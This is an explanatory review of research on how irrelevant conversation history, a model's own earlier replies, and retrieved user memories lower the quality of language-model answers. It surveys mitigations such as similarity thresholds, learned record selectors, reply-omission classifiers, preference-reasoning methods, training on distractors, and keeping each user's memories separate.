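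### When the model's own replies do the harm

In a long chat, the model wrote much of the history itself. Its replies can hurt its performance even when they are entirely about the user's problem, so experiments on them don't test the effect of irrelevance. These experiments still matter here because most of the unrelated conversations in earlier experiments also contained a chatbot's replies.

Şenol gave three models 48 mathematics problems, one piece of information at a time. The prompt contained the user's messages with the model's replies in one condition and without them in the other. The table shows how many problems each model solved at the last turn.

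| Model | With its replies | Without its replies | Solved only without replies | Solved only with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | 43 | 12 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 | 46 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 17 | 16 | 2 |

Keeping a model's earlier replies in the prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate from 0.896 to 0.688 and Mistral's from 0.354 to 0.063. Llama 4 Scout's rate also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. At each turn, the model had to give an answer or say that it needed more information. When Mistral's earlier replies were in the prompt, it tended to keep asking for more information even after it had received the last piece, apparently copying what it had done in those replies.

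As Şenol points out, removing the replies also shortens the prompt and changes the positions of the messages, so the content of the replies may not be the only cause. In a second experiment, the models had to track changing quantities, such as stock in several warehouses, over 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, although the questions were no harder. The replies remained almost as coherent as before. This is consistent with a model making an early mistake and then reasoning consistently from it, but doesn't prove that this happened.

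Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Reddit benchmark, ran a larger experiment with a control for length in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took nearly 3,000 finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece to one of five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again.

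The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but outcomes changed in 498 of the 1,924 conversations with a right or wrong final answer. The neutral replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, a net gain of 108 successes, or 5.6 percentage points. A system that always deleted old replies would do better overall on these tasks, but it would lose almost two correct answers for every three it gained.

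To check whether the benefit came from a shorter history, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short version raised the score by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068, so the main problem was probably the content of the old replies. Length could still have had a modest effect, because the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035. The long version also matched the original replies only in word count, not in token count.

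Some outcomes would have changed even without the edits. When the researchers repeated 60 of their edits twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. They therefore compared the neutral version with a new answer from the unedited history in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B. The neutral version scored 0.358 higher. A second attempt alone can't explain a gain that large, but its size isn't typical because the researchers had picked these conversations.

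The effect also depended heavily on the task and the model. Neutral replies raised scores by 0.223 when the model had to choose the right software functions, but lowered them by 0.133 in programming. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.149 lower on average. One possible reason for the difference between tasks is that an earlier draft of a program contains useful work, while a premature choice of function is mainly an error that the model may repeat. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

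Researchers tested which replies mattered by replacing one at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given in a single message. In 63.7 percent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. That figure overstates how often a single replacement helped, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. On average, 31.5 percent of the replacements helped, 10.8 percent hurt and the rest made no difference. Replies close to the final request had no more influence than earlier ones.

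In Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention on a reply didn't distinguish harmful replies, whose replacement helped, from those whose replacement changed nothing. This is a good reason to be cautious about the attention measurements by Lee and colleagues and in OP-Bench, although the tasks were different.

### Replies written by another model

If a model is misled by its own mistakes, it might do better with a history that a stronger model wrote. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models. One model wrote all the replies except the last, and another wrote the last one. The baseline was the second model working from its own replies, so the study did not test how models perform without history.

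In one test, the user asks ten questions about a passage, and the score measures the word overlap between the last answer and the correct one. In the other, the user adds new requirements over three turns, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and the model has to meet all of them by the end. The table shows some of the largest effects, in points out of 100.

| Wrote the earlier replies | Wrote the last reply | Test | Change from own history |
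|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 nano | Requirements | +13.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Requirements | −7.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Requirements | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 nano | Passage | +4.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Passage | −4.5 |

Most of the 72 pairings on each test showed no clear effect, but 16 were statistically significant on the passage test and 18 on the requirements test. Chance alone would produce about four on each test. The requirements test is harder to interpret because its score partly reflects how well the first model met the earlier requirements. A weak model that takes over from a strong one may get some credit for work it didn't do.

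The passage test is cleaner because only the last answer is scored and the passage stays in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower when the history contained any other model's replies than when it contained its own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B scored higher. So another model's replies don't always lower the score. Khraishi and colleagues think the model giving the last answer sometimes treats earlier answers as settled and stays consistent with them instead of rechecking the passage. They didn't check whether its errors repeated specific errors in the history.

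If it matters this much who wrote the earlier replies, the weaker chatbots' replies may explain some of the drop in performance that Hankache and colleagues found after unrelated chats.

### Which causes have experiments behind them?

An experiment that changes the supposed cause and measures the result is better evidence than a correlation. By that standard, the explanations differ considerably:

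| Explanation | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Intervention: masked filler lowered accuracy | Small models; most losses from history don't grow much with length |
| Attention spread thin | A proof, and correlations between attention and errors | No intervention shows that it causes the errors |
| Distracting content | Intervention: one added sentence lowered accuracy | Mathematics problems, not conversations |
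| Copying | Intervention: switching off attention heads reduced it | The correct answer stayed in first place throughout |
| Assuming that supplied text is relevant | Intervention: permission to ignore text recovered part of the loss | An old model, and most of the loss remained |
| Resolving "it" from the wrong conversation | Plausibility | No measurement with a stranger's history |
| Earlier replies | Intervention: neutral replies changed many outcomes | The replies were about the user's task |

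The interventions show that these causes can mislead a model, but not how much each contributes when a chatbot receives the wrong person's conversation. Distracting content seems the most likely main cause. Even a single distracting sentence can do harm, and it does more when its subject is close to the request. Copying partly explains how this happens. Length probably adds to the damage in very long histories, especially with smaller models.

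## How can a system stop irrelevant history from doing harm?

A system can keep irrelevant history out of the prompt or help the model ignore it. Both approaches have had some success, but filters also remove history that would have helped, and models still do badly when a prompt mixes useful and useless memories.

### From stored conversation to prompt

A typical retrieval system works in six steps:

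1. It limits the search to records that belong to the current user. A similarity score contains no information about ownership, so without this step a stranger's message on the same subject can outrank the user's own.
2. It splits the user's history into items. If each item is a whole conversation, one useful sentence brings dozens of useless ones with it. If each item is a single message, it may consist of "yes, the second one" and mean nothing alone.
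3. It turns each item into a vector with an embedding model, a program that places texts with similar meanings close together.
4. When a request arrives, it turns the request into a vector too and scores every item by cosine similarity.
5. It selects some of the items, usually a fixed number with the highest scores.
6. It inserts them into the prompt, often with a label and an instruction on how to use them.

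A system can store the right information and still retrieve it poorly. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) gives an example from Mem0, a program that stores memories for AI systems. When asked what an authentication service depends on and how it can fail, Mem0 returned one of the two relevant records and 17 irrelevant ones. Its precision, the share of returned records that were relevant, was 1/18, or about 6 percent. Its recall, the share of relevant records that it returned, was 1/2. A more specific question returned both relevant records, but also 16 irrelevant ones.

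### Why the system must be able to return nothing

Suppose a user's store contains four facts, and the user makes three requests on different days. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Stored fact | "Why is my sourdough so dense?" | "What is the capital of Mongolia?" | "Suggest a cake for Saturday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakes sourdough every weekend | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Has an oven that runs hot | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
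| Is allergic to walnuts | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Is flying to Lisbon in May | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

If a system always takes the top three, it adds the walnut allergy to the question about dense bread, where the allergy is irrelevant. It adds the trip to Lisbon, the allergy and the sourdough to the question about Mongolia, none of which is relevant to that question.

A minimum score of 0.40 fixes both problems. The bread question now gets the two facts that might help, and the question about Mongolia gets none. For this to work, the rest of the software has to send the request without memories when none meet the minimum, rather than fill the gap with the next best items.

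But the same minimum removes the walnut allergy from the cake request, where it matters most. Lowering the minimum to 0.30 restores it there but also brings it back into the bread question. No single minimum handles both requests correctly, because the allergy scores higher for the bread question, where it is useless, than for the cake request, where it is essential. Real scores can have the same fault, as the baiting requests in OP-Bench and the similarity test on RPEval showed.

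ChatGPT users can also keep all memories out of a conversation by starting an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat. This helps only if they realize beforehand that irrelevant memories will get in the way, and it removes useful memories too.

### Relevant items can still lower the score

Even history from the right user on the right subject doesn't guarantee a better answer. Before building PRIME, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Change My View by giving each of six models three items from the post author's history, either the most recent or the most similar to the new post. The score is again the average of four ranking measures.

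| Model | No history | Three most recent | Three most relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.44 | 26.27 | 26.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.58 | 26.88 | 25.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 25.60 | 26.67 | 26.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.89 | 25.51 | 25.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.24 | 30.65 | 30.10 |
| Phi-4 | 29.63 | 30.31 | 30.45 |

Four of the six models scored lower with relevant items than with no history. Recent items lowered the score for only two models, and four models scored higher with recent items than with relevant ones. The average scores across the models were 27.7 with no history, 27.7 with recent items and 27.4 with relevant items, so neither way of choosing items improved the average.

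The differences are small. With relevant items, Llama 3.1 8B had the right reply in its top three on about two fewer of the 133 posts (1.4 points), and Qwen2.5 7B chose the right reply first on about five fewer. But the choice of posts had lowered the no-history baseline for these two models, and they still did worse with relevant items than with no history.

Zhang and colleagues think selecting history by recency works better because a person's latest behaviour best predicts what they will do next. Another possible reason is that selecting by similarity retrieves posts on the same subject, while the task depends on which kind of argument persuades the author. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

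The four most recent history items improved Llama 3.1 8B's performance on each of five LaMP tasks. Accuracy rose from 44.7 to 49.6 percent for citations and from 33.6 to 43.6 percent for movie tags. For product ratings, mean absolute error fell from 0.313 to 0.268. But choosing history by recency has a weakness in a chatbot, where the last thing a user discussed may be unrelated to the next request.

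Zhang and colleagues left recalled items out of the final version of PRIME. Adding recent ones to it lowered the scores of five of the six models. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell the most, from 32.29 to 28.12.

### Learning which records to keep

A better selector would learn from results which records improve the answer, rather than choose records that resemble the request. Liu and colleagues, who replaced users' records with matched ones from other people in *Less Is Personal*, built such a system. It looks for a minimal sufficient profile, the smallest set of records that does nearly as well as the best available set.

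The ENOUGH system starts with an empty profile and up to 20 records found by ordinary retrieval. At each step, a small program called the controller either adds one of these records to the profile or stops. It can add up to ten records, or stop immediately and send the request without any history. The language model doesn't change, and it runs only once, after the controller stops.

The controller learns from requests with known answers. For each one, Liu and colleagues try many different profiles and calculate

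value = gain + 0.4 × specificity − 0.10 × cost.

The gain is how much the profile raises the per-token log-probability of the correct answer, compared with no profile. The number of tokens added counts against the profile. Liu and colleagues rescale all three quantities so they can combine them.

Specificity measures how much more a user's own record helps than matched records from other people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user's own record raises the log-probability by 0.030, and that matched records from three other people, each tried in the same position, change it by 0.012, 0.020 and −0.005. Liu and colleagues count negative effects as zero, so the average for the other people's records is about 0.011 and the specificity is 0.030 − 0.011 = 0.019. If the other people's records had helped as much as the user's own, the specificity would be zero, and the user's record would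 be useful only as a general example of the task.

A profile gets credit for specificity only if the model performs better with it than with no profile. Without that rule, a harmful profile could get credit just because strangers' records did even more harm. For the same reason, a drop in performance in a wrong-user control doesn't prove that the user's own history helps.

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B with fixed numbers of inserted records to see how much history is too much. The quality index combines six LaMP tasks, and the last column shows how often the result was worse than with an empty profile.

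| Records inserted | Quality index | Tokens added | Requests made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

With the user's own records, retrieved for relevance, average quality was above the no-history baseline at every history length. But even a single record made about one request in eight worse, and five records, which gave the best average, made nearly a quarter worse. These counts may include answers that were only slightly worse.

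ENOUGH scored 99.9, apparently on the same scale, and used 512 tokens. It made 15.0 percent of requests worse, about a third fewer than five fixed records did, and still produced better answers on average. Liu and colleagues also compared it with eight other retrieval methods, using two language models and two measures for each task, and it came first in all 24 comparisons. With Qwen3.5-9B, its accuracy on citations was 68.6 percent, against 64.5 for ordinary retrieval of five records and 67.1 for the best competitor. On movie tags, the figures were 53.9, 49.8 and 52.1.

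Three annotators also compared 400 headlines and paraphrased tweets from ENOUGH with those from a competitor that always selects five records, and preferred ENOUGH's in 58.7 percent of their judgements. The controller is fast, accounting for about 11 of the 370 milliseconds a typical request takes. But training it requires many examples with known answers, which ordinary chat rarely supplies.

### What a strict filter loses

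A selector that stops early sometimes leaves out a record that would have helped. Liu and colleagues measured this by making the controller add more records when it would have stopped.

| Extra records | Value increased | Answer improved, but value did not | No improvement | Answer worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 28.9% | 36.2% | 16.9% |
| 2 | 14.2% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 27.0% | 27.1% | 35.9% |

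Adding one more record after the controller stopped improved either the value or the answer in 46.9 percent of cases and worsened the answer in 16.9 percent. By this measure, the controller often stops slightly too early if only quality matters. With three extra records, improvements and losses were about equally common.

Much of this loss is by design, because the controller gives up small improvements to save tokens. When Liu and colleagues removed the token penalty from the formula, the quality index rose only from 99.9 to 100.2, while the average profile grew from 512 to 741 tokens. A developer who can spare the tokens might still choose the longer profiles.

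They also controlled what the retriever found. When no useful record was available, the controller correctly returned an empty profile every time. When one useful record was available, it still returned an empty profile in 18.2 percent of cases. Adding a near duplicate and then a random irrelevant record to the pool hardly changed the results, with harm rising from 12.0 to 13.1 percent. Adding a record on the right subject that conflicted with the user's behaviour raised harm to 19.0 percent. A plausible but misleading record was harder to reject than an irrelevant one, as with a similar author's profile on Change My View.

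Simpler filters can lose more of the benefit of relevant history. In OP-Bench, Hu and colleagues tested existing methods that correct over-personalization after retrieval. These methods brought only limited improvement and often lowered scores on LoCoMo, which tests how well a model uses the same kind of memories. Any fix therefore needs to be tested both on requests where the model should ignore the history and on requests that depend on it.

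### Deciding when to omit earlier replies

The problem of choosing what to keep from the current conversation is older than modern chatbots. Researchers in conversational question answering had already built programs that answered a series of questions about a text, where a question like "When did she leave?" makes sense only after an earlier one. *Attentive History Selection for Conversational Question Answering*, published by Qu and colleagues in 2019, is one example. According to Huang and colleagues, this research found that only some earlier turns help with the current question and that irrelevant ones can make the answer worse. But those conversations were between people, so they didn't contain a language model's long and sometimes mistaken replies.

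Huang and colleagues first estimated how often those replies cause problems. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for errors or habits carried over from earlier in the conversation, and it flagged 104, or 14.3 percent. The most common problem was ignoring a new instruction and continuing with the old task. In one case, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on some code, it wrote another version of the code instead.

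Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as passages from Wikipedia, and regenerated the 96 replies in the three most common categories. Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer flagged any of them. This is further evidence that the content of old replies does more damage than their length. But they repeated only the flagged cases, some of which might not have been flagged on a second attempt even with the original replies in place. They also checked only for carried-over errors, so the test wouldn't reveal new mistakes caused by removing the real replies.

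Deleting every old reply would spoil follow-up requests such as "The second reference doesn't work". Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the earlier replies. GPT-5 compared answers written with and without them, and the classifier learned to predict when the answer with the replies would win. It uses the position in the conversation, the length of the history, the kind of request, and embeddings of both the request and the history. The decision depends on

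score = P(keeping the replies wins) − λ × (length of the replies / average length).

The system keeps the old replies if their score reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the probability is 0.45, λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.30. Replies twice the average length score 0.25, so the system omits them. Replies half the average length score 0.40, so it keeps them.

The classifier retained over 99 percent of full-history performance while using 87 percent of the tokens, which is a modest reduction but not an improvement in the answers. It also worked well with other models without retraining, which suggests that what to keep depends more on the conversation than on the model. The classifier never removes the user's own messages, so it offers no protection when those are the irrelevant part.

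### Inferring whether a preference applies

Some irrelevant memories will get past any filter. RP-Reasoner, a method by Feng and colleagues, makes the model decide how each remembered preference relates to the request before answering. The idea comes from pragmatics, the study of how listeners infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Speakers leave out what they expect the listener to know and mention what the listener couldn't guess.

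Take a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The method considers the three labels from RPEval: ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. For each possible intention i, given the request q and the memory m, Bayes' rule gives

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m).

The term P(q | i, m) is the probability that a user with this intention would have phrased the request this way. Someone who wanted energetic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned it. P(i | m) is how plausible the intention is given the user's preferences. Language models are poor at estimating such probabilities directly, so RP-Reasoner only asks the model to rank the three intentions on each term, then adds the ranks.

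Suppose the wording of the request suggests the ranking ignore, support, dominate, while the user's love of rhythm suggests dominate, ignore, support. Adding each option's ranks gives 3 for ignore, 5 for support and 4 for dominate, so the model ignores the preference, which has the lowest sum. Ties are common with only three options. If the second ranking were support, ignore, dominate, then ignore and support would tie at 3, and RP-Reasoner would choose between them at random.

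The next table compares written answers from a prompt with a simple reminder and from RP-Reasoner. The numbers are percentages of correct results.

| Model | One irrelevant preference, left out | Three to eight, all irrelevant, all left out | Relevant and irrelevant mixed, all handled correctly | Mixed, share of preferences handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 → 78 | 8 → 42 | 2 → 3 | 52 → 51 |
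| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 → 72 | 0 → 42 | 2 → 4 | 58 → 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 → 70 | 0 → 63 | 1 → 1 | 56 → 59 |
| GPT-5 | 8 → 72 | 0 → 55 | 2 → 4 | 60 → 60 |

RP-Reasoner brings a very large improvement when the model should ignore every preference. It does little harm when a single preference is essential, since the three larger models still respected such preferences in at least 98 percent of answers. But it hardly helps when relevant and irrelevant preferences appear together, as they often will in a real store of memories.

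Faulty labels explain only part of the failure. When the three larger models used RP-Reasoner on mixed sets, they labelled every preference correctly in 20 to 29 percent of cases, but at most 4 percent of their written answers were fully correct. Recognizing irrelevant material seems easier than keeping it out of the answer, as in the test of subject changes by Sinha and colleagues.

Feng and colleagues also report that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80 percent of failures from a large commercial assistant, which they don't name. They tested only cases that this assistant had already gotten wrong, so the result doesn't measure performance on ordinary requests. RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73.4 percent of the cases and 83.4 percent of the individual preferences correctly, so "about 80 percent" falls between the two. Trying the same cases again with a standard prompt succeeded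 in 48.2 percent of them, so RP-Reasoner's gain over that prompt was about 25 points, which is still substantial. RP-Reasoner costs roughly twice as much to run as a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

### Telling or training a model to ignore irrelevant text

A plain instruction would be much simpler, but the evidence for it is mixed. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information recovered about a quarter of the performance lost on school mathematics problems. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026) lists two other remedies from the same work: showing the model solved examples that contain distractions, and generating several solutions and taking the most common answer.

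With personal memories, the instruction seems to help little and may backfire. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the reminder made almost no difference on RPEval's sets of several preferences, but on the failures from the commercial assistant, the success rate fell from 48.2 percent without it to 12.6 percent with it. Feng and colleagues don't explain the drop, but mentioning the preferences again may draw more attention to them. A useless number in a school problem is also easier to recognize than a useless preference, because the problem has a single right answer.

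Training can change how a model treats irrelevant text, without an instruction in every prompt. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues did this for document search in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2024), training a model on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages. The mix is important because a model trained only on irrelevant passages could learn to ignore every passage, including the ones it needs.

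*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes how to build such examples. The researchers start with an instruction, its data and the correct output. They then make several versions by adding one to three competing instructions and up to three pieces of unrelated data, each in its own labelled block. A separate block specifies which instruction and data the model should use. The correct output stays the same in every version, so training penalizes the model whenever the additions change its answer.

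In a chat, the newest message contains the instruction, but nothing specifies which parts of the history the model should use. For example, the request "Make it shorter" refers to an earlier reply, and the model has to work out which one. Training with explicit labels may therefore transfer only partly to conversation history.

Lee and colleagues, who measured how random chats affect reasoning models, built a training set closer to this problem, called NoisyInstruct. It combines ordinary requests with random documents, random chats and passages written to mislead, and it also includes hints. They took the material from different sources than their test and removed close matches, so a trained model couldn't do well by remembering test items. They used the set to train models in two ways, by giving them correct answers to imitate and by rewarding good answers they produced themselves.

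Models may already have some of the ability that this training is meant to strengthen. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies prompts containing instructions that the model should not follow. In every model tested, the correct output had lower perplexity, meaning higher probability per token, than the output that followed the distraction. A model can still produce the wrong text because it writes one token at a time, and an early mistake can lead it to continue down the wrong path. The researchers took this as a reason to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples with rewards for staying on the right task.

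### When several people share one assistant

All these methods depend on the system searching the right person's history. A system that keeps everyone's records in one pool and relies on a filter to separate them can search the wrong person's. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* includes a test of whether one user's memories stay out of another's results. The program AgentMemory failed that test and also failed to keep different contexts apart. According to a later bug report, part of AgentMemory's shared search code did not filter memories by the agent they belonged to.

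*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar leak, which Mudgal and colleagues traced to a search of pooled records that returned another user's entries. Storing each user's records separately is safer than filtering a shared pool, where one forgotten filter can expose everybody. The survey also describes a problem that separate storage doesn't solve. If an assistant mentions a personal detail, the user's reply may refer to it, and the system may store that reply as further evidence about the user. An irrelevant memory could become more prominent each time the assistant brings it up.

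Private facts can also enter the wrong store when a system writes memories, before any search. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) plants invented personal facts in files that an AI agent may come across while working, such as a half-completed loan application. It records whether the agent opens the file, whether the fact then reaches the text from which the system writes memories, and whether it ends up in the user's own store or another user's. This shows at which step the separation fails. In a survey, users also differed on what counts as private, so a single list of forbidden topics won't work.

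If a system keeps each user's history completely separate, it can't use what it learns from one person to help others. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) introduces ShareMem, which shares reusable experience between users but keeps their preferences separate. For example, an agent that has learned how to change a booking on an airline's website could use the same steps for everyone, but one passenger's preference for window seats should affect only that passenger.

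In a group chat, the system has to search a history shared by several people. *GroupMemBench* (2026) tests whether a memory built from group conversations can answer correctly for the member who is asking. The benchmark includes questions that identify the asker only as "I", members whose preferences conflict, and terms that mean different things to different members. The same question may need different answers depending on who asks it. If two colleagues each write "When is my deadline?", a search for similar text could easily return the wrong colleague's date, since both deadlines match the question equally well.

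Sometimes one reply has to suit a whole group. If the group asks where to have dinner, one member's allergy, another's budget and a third's change of plan may all be relevant. A filter that admitted only the asker's records would remove facts needed for the answer. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) reports that systems designed for one user fail in distinct ways in groups. It also notes that earlier tests mainly measure recall, so they don't show whether a system that finds the right memories can use them to give a suitable answer.
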